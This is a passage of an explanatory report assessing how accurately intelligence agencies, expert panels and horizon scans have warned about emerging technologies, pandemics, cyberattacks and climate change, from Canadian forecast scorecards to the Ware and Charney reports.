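Most public intelligence reports, like the World Economic Forum's survey rankings, cover dangers so broad that nobody can say exactly when they were wrong. The best exception is a Canadian government unit whose analysts put numbers on most of their forecasts. They were right very often, but they were forecasting politics in the Middle East and Africa, usually no more than a year ahead. No comparable score exists for any agency's warnings about technology. The American long-range reports named some broad dangers early, including cyberattacks and pandemics, but were much worse at identifying which technologies would matter.

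### The Canadian scorecard

The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes reports on foreign affairs for Canada's Privy Council Office and other senior officials. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the fifteen analysts in its Middle East and Africa division gave most of their forecasts a probability on a scale from 0 to 10. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 of the forecasts after two outside experts established what had happened.

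In 94% of their forecasts, the analysts gave the actual outcome a better than even chance. Their Brier score, a measure of error on which 0 is perfect, was 0.074. The study's figures imply that neither outcome was rare, so simple strategies would have done much worse. Always picking the more common outcome would have been right about 60% of the time, and always forecasting the average rate at which events happened would have scored 0.24. The analysts' probabilities accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

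The Canadian analysts were also underconfident. They would have done better to say 90% when they said 75%, and 10% when they said 25%. Corrections like these would have cut the typical gap between their probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The analysts were most underconfident on the harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes think they were cautious because they had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical officials. But the NATO officials whom Friedman tested were overwhelmingly overconfident. A manager, and often several colleagues, had reviewed each Canadian forecast, which may explain part of the difference.

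Warnings about new technologies are very often conditional, or say only that something "could" happen, so the study would have left many of them out. Of the 3,881 judgements in the reports, it excluded the 15% that were conditional, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", and the quarter that explained events instead of predicting them. Of the remaining 2,315 forecasts, 16% used words such as "could" or "might", which the division considered too vague to express as a number. About a fifth of those with numbers had outcomes too unclear to grade. The good result did not depend on the last two exclusions. Putting the unclear cases back raised the Brier score only to 0.090, and treating each "could" as 50% raised it to 0.097.

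The Canadian research continued for roughly a decade. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) report that the forecasts were accurate and underconfident whether or not the analysts had attached numbers to them, but that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own understanding of words such as "likely". The secretariat removed the numbers before it sent its reports out, so officials may have received less accurate forecasts than the ones the researchers scored. Mandel and Irwin recommend keeping the numbers in, and note that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy at all.

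### Analysts against markets and superforecasters

American intelligence agencies have run a prediction market on a classified network, where analysts trade on whether events will happen and the price serves as a probability. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner compared this market with ordinary intelligence reports on 99 questions. The reports rarely contained numbers, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) than these estimates.

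Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputes the finding. The five readers had written down their own forecasts before they opened each report, and Mandel argues that they could not simply put those opinions aside. The readers who forecast well themselves also produced the most accurate estimates of what the reports meant, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of scores. Mandel's reanalysis gives these averages:

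| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own updated forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

Working alone, the readers did about as well as the market. They did worse only when they had to guess what someone else's prose meant. Their later improvement doesn't prove that the reports helped, because the readers had also seen newer information by then. These figures also don't show that Canadian analysts, who scored 0.074, are better than American ones, because the questions were different.

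Mandel adds that the traders in the market and the analysts worked under unequal conditions. Traders choose their questions, revise their forecasts when they like and learn how accurate they were, while analysts writing reports usually get assigned topics and deadlines. Mandel suggests a fairer trial in which traders and analysts answer the same questions, with the analysts working under their usual conditions.

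Comparisons with superforecasters have a similar problem. In 2013 David Ignatius reported in the *Washington Post* that the best forecasters in a government-funded tournament had been about 30% more accurate than analysts who could read secret material. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and argued that part of this advantage came from how the tournament's organisers combined individual forecasts. When outsiders and analysts traded in separate prediction markets, the two groups did about equally well. The evidence suggests that secret information helps analysts less on such questions than one might expect, but it can't show who would be better at warning about a technology ten years ahead.

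### How the council made *Global Trends*

Each edition of *Global Trends* looked about thirteen to twenty years ahead. For *Global Trends 2015* (2000), the National Intelligence Council held two workshops to identify the main forces shaping the world, then a series of conferences with universities, research institutes and military colleges. It projected population and natural resources largely by extending existing trends, but for technology it distilled expert opinion. That method did worst in Mullins's study, though the evidence was thin.

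The council consulted more widely over time. For the 2004 edition it drew on hundreds of experts across five continents, and for the 2021 edition it also spoke to high-school students in Washington and civil society groups in Africa. Each edition had its own method. In 2021 the council began with population, the environment, economics and technology, then considered how people and states might respond, and then wrote scenarios around the main uncertainties.

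Before starting on the 2012 edition of *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic review of the first four. According to the council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, the reviewers found that the forecasts were often right about the direction of change but tended to underestimate its speed. China, for example, gained power faster than each edition forecast. The reviewers also wanted more attention to sudden shocks and to second- and third-order consequences. Paying too little attention to those consequences is a serious weakness in technology warnings, because much of the harm from an invention comes from what people do after adopting it.

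The 1997 edition, for example, predicted that precision weapons would make wars smaller and cheaper by 2010. Joshua Foust of the American Security Project, a US research group, pointed out that such weapons reduced some costs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but that neither war was small. James Joyner summarised Foust's criticisms for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute.

Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like*, published as 2020 began, lists six things that the council got right in the 2004 edition, three that it got partly right and four that it got wrong. The council correctly foresaw rivalry between the United States and China and a North Korean nuclear crisis. It wrongly believed that Russia was too weak to be a major global power, and so did not foresee Russian interference in American and European elections. The item closest to a technology forecast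 was a scenario in which a new Islamic caliphate won followers online. Islamic State later did this, although the council had imagined a moderate young preacher as the founder.

This is a rough measure of the council's accuracy. A journalist chose the thirteen items, and Defense One counted fiction as prediction. It credited the council with foreseeing "America First" politics because an invented UN secretary-general mentions such groups in her diary, and penalized it because a scenario about war over Taiwan had not come true.

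Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock argued in *Foreign Policy* in 2012 that nobody could score reports like *Global Trends* because their claims seldom came with probabilities, and they urged the council to start including them. Foust drew almost the opposite lesson from the failures of the 1997 edition. Foust thinks such studies work best when they are vague, because any specific prediction will almost certainly be wrong, and that their value lies in encouraging leaders to build adaptable institutions. Foust may be right about the reports' value, but a government needs probabilities to decide which of the council's warnings to act on.

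### What successive editions warned of

The National Intelligence Council's warnings about pandemics were early and fairly specific. In the 2008 edition, a passage headed *Potential Emergence of a Global Pandemic* described a new, highly transmissible respiratory disease emerging by 2025, with governments struggling to control people's movements. It named bird flu as the most likely source but also mentioned coronaviruses. In 2012 the council listed a severe pandemic among eight shocks that could upset its projections. One scenario in the 2017 edition included a pandemic in 2023 that sharply reduced travel. COVID-19 arrived about eleven years after the first of these warnings. None of them gave a probability, so they offered little help in deciding how much to spend on preparation. *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* admitted that the council had "lacked a full picture" of how much disruption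 a pandemic could cause.

The council wrote in 2000 that growing dependence on computer networks was making vital American infrastructure a more attractive target for cyberattacks, and that the attackers might remain anonymous. It said it did not know whether cyber warfare would ever become decisive. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. The council's warning was sound but not very original, because a US presidential commission had said much the same in 1997.

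The 2000 edition also warned that advances in biotechnology would help America's enemies to wage biological warfare or commit bioterrorism. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States the following year, but anthrax is an old weapon and the attack did not require new biotechnology. No publicly known attack has yet confirmed the warning about biotechnology advances. It may still prove right, and because the edition gave no probability, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

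The same edition misjudged the internet's effect in China but anticipated a possible effect in the Middle East. The National Intelligence Council expected that Beijing's ability to control information would be "sharply reduced" by 2015. Instead, China built one of the world's most extensive systems of online censorship. The council also named "the sudden rise of a Web-connected opposition" as a development that could upset its forecast for the Middle East. In 2011, protesters who had organised partly through social media helped to bring down governments in Tunisia and Egypt. In both cases the council was right that the internet would spread, but the difficulty was judging who would gain from it.

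The council was late to cover AI. The technology chapter of the 2000 edition had headings for information technology, biotechnology and "other technologies", which meant new materials and nanotechnology. By 2017 the council was warning that automation and AI might change industries faster than economies could adjust, and put people out of work. The 2021 edition, published less than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, described AI as one of a handful of technologies likely to transform life by 2040.

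### Six technologies for 2025

The National Intelligence Council's clearest attempt to predict which technologies would matter most was *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), a report it commissioned from the American firm SRI Consulting Business Intelligence to support the 2008 edition. The report defines a disruptive technology as one that could noticeably strengthen or weaken American power, even temporarily. The firm's analysts started with 102 candidates, grouped and screened them, and kept the six they thought most likely to have such an effect by 2025. They wrote four scenarios for each technology, so the list of six is much easier to check for accuracy than the text about each one.

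| Technology | What the firm thought might happen | What had happened by about 2025 | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biogerontechnology (slowing ageing) | Longer, healthier lives and strain on pensions | No treatment proven to slow human ageing | No |
| Energy storage | A shift away from fossil fuels | More than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric | Yes |
| Biofuels | Less dependence on foreign oil | About 4% of the energy used in transport | Little |
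| Clean coal | A cleaner future for coal power, or costly failure | Very few power plants captured their carbon; coal fell from half of US electricity to about 15% | No |
| Service robotics | More autonomous military machines; use by terrorists | Drones transformed the war in Ukraine, and Islamic State had used commercial ones | Yes, mainly in war |
| The Internet of Things | Everyday objects online, with new security risks | Billions of connected devices, many of them insecure | Yes |

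On these grades, three of the six technologies mattered. Biofuels could also count under a looser standard, because almost all petrol sold in America contains them. Robotics is one of the three, but a stricter standard might exclude it because the home and care robots that the firm described are still uncommon.

The best warning concerned the Internet of Things, meaning ordinary objects connected to the internet. The firm's analysts wrote that such objects could spread security risks far more widely than the internet had, and that careless companies and governments might let criminals exploit them. In October 2016 attackers used a network of hacked cameras and other household devices to knock Twitter, Netflix and many other sites offline. The analysts also imagined new vehicles arriving in the United States already infected with malicious software. In January 2025 the US government, fearing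 something similar, issued a rule to keep Chinese software out of connected cars.

Three out of six may be an excellent result or a mediocre one, depending on how many of the 96 candidates that the firm rejected also turned out to matter. If ten of all 102 mattered, the firm flagged three of those ten and three of the 92 that did not matter, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 9. If thirty mattered, the ratio would be 2.4. The other 96 have not been graded, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

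The list omitted several of the most important technologies of the period. Smartphones and social networks were missing, though both already existed in 2008. So was hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil and gas from shale and did more than biofuels or clean coal to end America's dependence on foreign energy. The omission of modern gene editing is more understandable, since scientists did not develop the CRISPR method until 2012.

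The National Intelligence Council's list mentions AI only as something robots still lacked. The firm that prepared the list thought truly intelligent robots unlikely by 2025, "the key barrier being AI". This was a reasonable view of robots, but it led the analysts to look for AI's effects in the wrong place. In their most optimistic scenario, intelligent machines look after the elderly and take over skilled factory work, and unemployment rises as manual labour becomes outdated. By 2025 chatbots were writing essays and computer code for hundreds of millions of people, while most manual workers had not yet encountered a capable robot.

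### Gene editing and AI in the yearly assessments

The annual US threat assessment mainly covers the coming year, so it can give little lead time. But it does show when the agencies began to take a technology seriously enough to warn Congress about it in public.

In February 2016 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, surprised many biologists by listing gene editing under weapons of mass destruction in the annual threat assessment. He argued that the technique was cheap, widely available and improving quickly, and that research in countries with different ethical standards raised the risk of someone creating a harmful organism. A year later the agencies moved gene editing to a section on emerging technologies and wrote more about regulation and less about weapons. In the 2019 edition they again linked it to new biological warfare agents.

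Gene editing has stayed in the assessments since then. In the latest edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) warns that gene editing, synthetic biology and related advances could produce new biological threats or lead to the accidental release of a pathogen. After ten years, no publicly known attack has involved an organism made by gene editing. Ten years is too short a time to call the warning false, especially as the agencies never said how likely such an attack was or when it might happen.

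In the first of these assessments, the agencies also warned that wider use of AI could increase vulnerability to cyberattack, help foreign weapons and intelligence programmes, cause accidents and destroy jobs. In 2019 they added that adversaries would probably use deepfakes, realistic but false video and audio, to influence the public. A fake video of Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender appeared in 2022. The agencies published no assessment in 2020. By 2023 they were warning that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than governments and companies could act to prevent dangerous outcomes.

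Most of the AI section in the 2026 edition concerns international competition. The U.S. Intelligence Community describes China's aim of overtaking the United States in AI by 2030, the importance of advanced chips and the use of AI to help choose targets in recent wars. It also says that humans must "maintain control of the machines", and that engineers should reduce the risks of autonomous AI before armed forces and intelligence agencies deploy it widely. The statement does not describe how people might lose control, how likely that is or what damage would follow, and in some ways the 2016 list was more specific.

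The 2026 document also treats AI largely apart from other dangers. It notes that AI could influence cyber operations, but its chapter on cyber threats never mentions AI. AI is also missing from the advances that it says could lead to new biological threats. The section on AI doesn't use words such as "probably" and "almost certainly", which appear elsewhere in the document and which readers can convert into rough probabilities.

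The public record may understate what the agencies foresaw, because officials give policymakers more detail in classified briefings. Those briefings could include a specific warning about AI. On the published evidence, the agencies took up gene editing and AI within about four years of the breakthroughs of 2012, when CRISPR arrived and neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. That is respectable for a document about the year ahead. But scientists had warned first, and Clapper's passage on gene editing referred to biologists' own concerns.

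### The closure of the *Global Trends* group

In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, cut several offices, including the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*. To support its charge of political bias, ODNI said the agenda behind the rejected draft ran counter to "all of the current President's national security priorities". This complaint has little to do with accuracy, because a forecast can contradict a president's priorities and still be right.

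ODNI reduced other work on long-range dangers at the same time. It scaled back its biosecurity centre, saying that global health was well outside its core mission. It also told IARPA, the intelligence research agency that had sponsored large forecasting tournaments, to focus on near-term gaps rather than long-term ideas that might never become relevant.

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that *Global Trends* had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on its authors "offensive and wrong". He also warned that the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials told the *New York Times* that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil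 fuels.

The earlier editions offer little support for either side. The academics who reviewed the first four found many faults, but the council's summary of their findings does not mention partisanship. ODNI's accusation concerns a much later draft, and its fact sheet quotes no sentences from that draft.

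## Have expert panels and scientific committees given good early warning?

Expert panels usually publish their evidence along with their conclusions, so outsiders can check their warnings more easily than those of intelligence agencies. Some of those warnings were very good. In 1970 a US military task force explained why computers shared over unprotected telephone lines could not keep information secret. In 1979 a group of climate scientists estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and their central figure is still the best estimate. But these cases are famous partly because the panels were right. When researchers followed up all fifteen topics on one panel's list, they found that five had become widely important within ten years, six moderately important, and four had come to little or nothing.

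### How a panel reaches a warning

A panel starts with a mandate, usually a question from the body that pays for the work. A narrow question helps the members give a definite answer, but they may never discuss a danger just outside that question.

The choice of members also limits what a panel can notice. The National Research Council, which carried out studies for the US National Academies, found that the groups listing emerging military technologies during the Cold War were mostly older, white, English-speaking men from government and the armed forces. It thought this might not have mattered much while everyone knew who the adversary was, but that important inventions could now come from almost anywhere. Even organisers who look for variety can struggle to find it. After ten years of running an annual horizon scan for threats to wildlife, Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) wrote in *Conservation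 issues on the horizon* that they had found it particularly hard to recruit people who understood a wide range of new technologies.

Members then have to decide how much evidence a warning needs. Accepting early hints will produce more false alarms, but waiting for well-established findings will make the warning late.

Finally, most panels have to agree on a text. Agreement gives a warning authority, but members who disagree about how bad something could be may find it easiest to leave out the worst possibility. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the panel thought the published research too thin to support an estimate. When the IPCC included an estimate six years later,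 the top of the range for 2100 rose to 98 centimetres. Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, found that climate scientists had more often underestimated than exaggerated such changes, and called this "erring on the side of least drama".

Some horizon scans use a version of the Delphi method, so members don't have to agree on a statement. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes the conservation scan. About 25 people each submit a few topics anonymously and score everyone's topics in private. Two or three members, usually not specialists in the topic, then look for evidence for and against each shortlisted one. After a discussion the members score the topics again, and the top fifteen go into the published list. But an average can still hide a minority's warning, as the median did in Japan's surveys. Participants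 also tend to favour dangers they have already heard of, so the organisers now set aside most topics that over 55% of the members already know.

### Computer security

In 1967 the US Defense Department was buying computers that many people could use at once from separate terminals, and it needed to protect classified information on them. It convened a task force under Willis Ware of RAND, with members from the CIA, the National Security Agency, IBM and several universities. The resulting Defense Science Board report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report in computer science.

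The task force concluded that existing technology could protect such a system if every user had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on a protected line. It could not protect one in an "open environment", where people without clearance connected from unprotected terminals over unprotected lines. The members expected the problem to spread well beyond the Defense Department. They disagreed only about "a few fine details", so consensus doesn't seem to have weakened this warning.

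Thirteen years later, teenagers in Milwaukee used home computers and telephone lines to break into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. In 1986 a West German hacker began searching American military computers for material to sell to the KGB. The task force had described these kinds of break-in.

Few people outside government could read the warning in time to act on it. The Defense Department classified the Defense Science Board report, although according to its own cover note, everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library. RAND reissued it for the public in October 1979, so the public had about four years' warning instead of thirteen. Ware had at least described the general problem at a computing conference in 1967. In *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, a note on the report's history, Ware (2000) credits the report with launching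 computer security within the Defense Department.

A National Research Council committee gave a broader warning in *Computers at Risk* (1991). It wrote that computers now controlled electricity, aviation and finance, and that a future terrorist might "do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". The committee knew of no successful, systematic attempt to subvert a critical system, but it expected the country's luck to "soon run out". It also named computerised voting as a possible target.

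Most of this came true, though some took longer than "soon" suggests. CRN's *Many U.S. Companies At Risk For Cyberattacks* estimated that by 2001 American companies were spending about $12.3 billion a year cleaning up after computer viruses. The attack that cut off electricity in Ukraine came 24 years after the warning. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole hundreds of thousands of voters' records from an American state's registration system, although investigators found no sign that it had changed any votes. The main culprits have been criminals and governments rather than terrorists. Cyberattacks have cost a great deal of money but killed far fewer people than bombs.

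The committee was less original than the Ware task force, because a self-copying program had already disabled thousands of computers on the early internet in 1988. Its advice also had little effect. In *announcing a new CSTB report on cybersecurity*, an email about the National Research Council's review of its own reports, Lin (2002) wrote that security practice had hardly changed in a decade. The computer scientist Spafford (2022) blames commercial incentives, since companies sell more systems when they leave the protections weak. This neglect makes the warning easier to judge, because people can't easily claim that a prediction failed because everyone heeded it, or that it succeeded by chance over a few quiet years.

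### Carbon dioxide

The most accurate warning came from nine scientists who met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1979. The White House science adviser had asked the National Academy of Sciences whether forecasts of warming from carbon dioxide were sound. The group, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, examined the work of two teams of climate modellers but included neither team's leader. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the earth's surface by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The Charney report also predicted more warming near the poles, and a delay of perhaps several decades while the oceans absorbed heat. It cautioned that much more warming might be unavoidable by the time the change was obvious.

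In 2021 the IPCC estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would most likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, the same as the Charney group's in 1979. The Arctic has warmed several times faster than the rest of the world. If general acceptance dates from 1995, when the IPCC first found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, the group's warning came 16 years earlier. A presidential science panel had raised the alarm in 1965, but the Charney group was the first to give an official estimate with a stated margin of error.

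Temperature records offer a rougher check. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so the eventual warming from a rise in concentration is:

warming = S × log₂(new concentration / old concentration)

Here S is the warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide rose from about 337 parts per million in 1979 to about 427 in 2025, roughly a third of a doubling. The group's central estimate implies about 1°C of eventual warming from that rise, with a full range of 0.5 to 1.5°C. The earth has warmed by nearly 1°C since 1979. The close match is partly luck, because the formula leaves out the delay caused by the oceans, which reduces the warming so far, and other greenhouse gases, which increase it.

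Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, tested seventeen temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observed warming. Some of the others had the physics right but had assumed the wrong emissions, and after the researchers adjusted for this, fourteen of the seventeen matched. The study didn't test the Charney report, which made no prediction for any particular year, but it shows that the kind of model the Charney group relied on was already good at the time.

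### Genetic engineering and the misuse of biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus or for a toxin might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences under Paul Berg asked researchers to pause certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next.

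They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. They also listed experiments that nobody should yet attempt, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. They admitted in their statement that the hazards were very hard to estimate, and they gave no probabilities.

The feared harm did not appear. Researchers have since carried out huge numbers of such experiments, and no confirmed outbreak has come from one (the origin of COVID-19 remains disputed). The precautions may have helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the US government began to relax them in the late 1970s and no harm followed. By then, researchers had also tested the risk directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

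Under strict scoring rules, Asilomar was a false alarm. It caused little delay, since the pause lasted months and the first medicine from the technique, human insulin, reached patients in the 1980s. A different choice of members might have shortened the pause further. Specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria concluded at a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that the usual laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic.

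The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on accidents. The accident that participants warned of did not happen, but by the time they met, the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons.

Three decades later, two National Research Council committees examined how biology could be misused. The first, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2004. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out, including those that would make a germ spread more easily, infect new species or resist vaccines. The second, led by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, argued in 2006 that governments were paying too much attention to lists of known germs, and that advances in other parts of biology could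 also be misused.

The Fink committee's list was a good guide to later research. About seven years after it appeared, in 2011, two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The announcements provoked a worldwide argument about whether to publish the details. However, the committee was partly describing the recent past, since Australian researchers had reported in 2001 that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice.

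No publicly known attack has used a germ made by any of these methods. But the committees, like the intelligence agencies, gave no probability or date, so twenty years without a known attack is only slight evidence against their warnings. They correctly predicted what biologists would become able to do, but nobody yet knows whether they were right about the danger.

### What happens when someone grades the whole list

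The conservation scan is a fairer test because its organisers revisited every topic on their first list. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010) began with 61 suggestions. The organisers cut these to 41 by scoring them for importance and for how little known they were, then chose 15 after a meeting in Cambridge. They started the exercise partly because conservationists had failed to foresee the environmental harm from biofuels.

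In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed what had become of the fifteen topics. They wrote a short literature review of each topic, counted articles on it in scientific journals and the news, and then used a Delphi-style process to score how its importance had changed.

| Effect after about ten years | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread | 5 | 33% |
| Moderate | 6 | 40% |
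| Low | 1 | 7% |
| Had not emerged | 3 | 20% |

The best warning was about microplastics, tiny fragments of plastic that build up in soil and water. In 2010, 77% of the conservation organisations that answered a survey had not heard of the problem, according to Wintle and colleagues. The panel's members were looking for obscure topics, so a success rate of one in three, or nearly three in four if moderate effects count, is impressive. The work was also cheap, with an annual budget of £9,000.

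There are three reasons to discount the result a little. Eight of the nine people who wrote the review had also helped write the original list. Two of the five big successes, laboratory-grown meat and the use of mobile phones to observe nature, were mainly opportunities rather than dangers. The grading seems to have rewarded attention as well as real effects, because laboratory-grown meat counted as a big success even though no country had allowed its sale when the review came out in 2019.

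The review measured only precision, the share of selected issues that became important, so it cannot show what the scan missed. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that the missed issues still need study. The 46 rejected suggestions would be a good place to start. If a third of those had also become widely important, the members' choices would have added little. A study of them would have to separate the suggestions that the members thought unimportant from those they rejected as already known.

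Sutherland and colleagues also looked for a link between members' expertise and the topics chosen over ten years of scans, and found little evidence of one. This suggests that members were not simply promoting their own subjects.

Later reviews of the scans have been more selective. The 2015 scan quoted a projection that electric cars might make up 2% of the world's passenger cars by 2020. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025* reports that they "far exceeded" this projection, citing their 5% share of sales in 2020. But only about 1% of the cars on the road that year were electric, so the projection was too high. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* looks back at six topics from 2016. It counts one of them, artificial superintelligence, as having developed rapidly, although its examples are ordinary AI tools for tasks such as identifying species.

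In 2004 Simpson and colleagues estimated both a hit rate and a false alarm rate for Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre. The centre told the health service which new drugs, devices and procedures were likely to have a large impact, and the study compared its predictions with experts' judgements three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that had a large impact and 27% of those that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. Only 14% of its warnings were correct, because very few technologies had a large impact. For the same reason the hit rate is uncertain, with a margin of error from 36% to 92%.

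These figures measure impact on a health service, which is easier to foresee than harm from a technology nobody has used. But they are among the few for any panel-like body that cover the technologies it dismissed as well as those it flagged. Judging by these figures, a warning from such a body should raise concern moderately, and the lack of a warning is more informative, because 98% of the technologies the centre did not flag proved unimportant.

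### Attempts to build a permanent lookout

A committee's report starts to go out of date once the committee disbands, so US defence officials asked the National Research Council how to build a system that would watch for disruptive technologies continuously. The Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) examined three existing systems and found none that met all its requirements.

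Delta Scan, a British government project, had gathered the views of over 250 experts on the next fifty years of science. The committee found its forecasts insightful but not very surprising. They mostly concerned well-understood technologies, offered only one vision of the future and paid too little attention to unlikely shocks and indirect effects. One forecast was that radio tags would be in wide use by 2015 and that people would be able to search online for mislaid belongings. The accompanying text lists the benefits for shops, hospitals and people who mislay things, including easier tracking of patients, but does not mention that someone could use the tags to track people against their will.

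TechCast, which began at George Washington University, asked about a hundred experts when technologies would arrive and how large their markets would be. Its administrators chose the topics and did not disclose how they screened them. X2, run by the Institute for the Future, collected signs of change from scientists around the world, but more than half of these signs came from Americans. Too few people rated each X2 forecast to produce meaningful probabilities. All three systems worked only in English.

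The committee compared these systems with a list of desirable features but did not check how often their forecasts had come true. A system could therefore meet every requirement and still forecast poorly. Still, some of the faults the committee found could plausibly cause missed warnings, especially the neglect of indirect effects, which reviewers also criticised in *Global Trends*.

The US Congress used to have its own permanent office for studying new technologies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which opened in 1974 and produced around 750 reports before Congress cut off its funding in 1995. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans oversaw it. Outside experts advised on each study, but OTA's own staff wrote the report and usually set out several policy options instead of recommending one. The experts did not have to agree on the text, so OTA avoided one of the pressures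 that make panels cautious. Critics complained that its studies took too long to be useful in debates on legislation.

Some of OTA's warnings were specific. In 1990 it reported that saboteurs could black out a large region for a long time by destroying a few important electricity substations. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation in California, though the power company avoided a major blackout. In 2022 gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut off about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. OTA was right about the method 23 years before the California attack, but nobody has yet caused damage on the scale it described. In 1987 it also reported on the electronic monitoring of office workers, which has since become far more common. Two good examples from 750 reports are too few to judge OTA's overall accuracy, and nobody seems to have graded the rest.

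### Does it help to know the mechanism?

The panels' record is mixed, possibly because they do best when they know how a harm would come about and can measure it, and worst when the harm depends on how people will use a technology.

| Panel | Warning | Lead time | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ware task force, 1970 | Shared computers open to outsiders cannot protect secrets | 13 years | Borne out |
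| *Computers at Risk*, 1991 | Attackers will disrupt vital computer systems | 24 years to the first attack on a power grid | Borne out, but slowly |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Engineered bacteria might escape and cause disease | None | No confirmed case |
| Charney group, 1979 | About 3°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide | 16 years | Borne out |
| Biosecurity committees, 2004–2006 | New research might help someone make a biological weapon | About 7 years to the foreseen experiments | Experiments done, no known attack |

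The Charney report fits this explanation well. Its panel could measure carbon dioxide and calculate its effect on heat without guessing anyone's intentions. *Changing Climate*, a 1983 National Research Council report, kept much the same estimate of warming. But its committee included economists and also had to consider how societies would adapt, and it advised "caution, not panic". Asilomar fits too, because nobody there had measured whether the bacteria could spread disease, and the fear shrank once researchers did. The biosecurity committees described the experiments accurately but could not say whether anyone would misuse them.

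The warnings about computers are an exception, because both panels were right even though every break-in depends on a person deciding to attack. The likely reason is that many people can profit from breaking into computers, so someone will probably exploit any weakness. Very few people have anything to gain from starting an epidemic. Panels may therefore be able to foresee misuse fairly well when it is easy and profitable, even if they know nothing about who will do it. Electronic monitoring at work is similar, since employers had an obvious reason to want it.

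The conservation scan also contains exceptions. One of its topics was a change in bacteria that remove nitrogen from coastal waters. Scientists had measured this change in the sediment of a Rhode Island bay, but Sutherland and Ockendon name it among the topics that did not grow in importance. The use of phones to observe nature spread widely even though it depended entirely on what people chose to do, so a good understanding of what people want may be a better guide than a measurement from one place.

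Five well-known cases cannot settle the question, especially when the person sorting them already knows how each one ended. The conservation scans, which have produced about 250 topics since 2010, could provide a better test. Roughly a hundred of those topics are at least ten years old. Someone who did not know the outcomes could sort these older topics by whether the mechanism was understood and whether the effect depended on people's choices, and a second person could then grade how each one turned out.

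## What has journalism caught early, and what has it missed?

People usually hear about an expert panel's warning from a journalist. Journalists also investigate dangers themselves and sometimes publish predictions. Their best work on technology has exposed harm that was already happening, often with documents or testimony from former employees. They have been less reliable at conveying how uncertain a new risk is, and the experts they quote most tend to forecast worse than the ones they ignore.

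These activities need different tests. An investigation succeeds if its facts are right and it appears while people can still limit the damage. A journalist who passes on scientists' warnings has done well if readers learn what the scientists think and how sure they are, but most of the credit for foresight belongs to the scientists. Only predictions can be judged just by whether they came true.

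### Uncovering harm that has already begun

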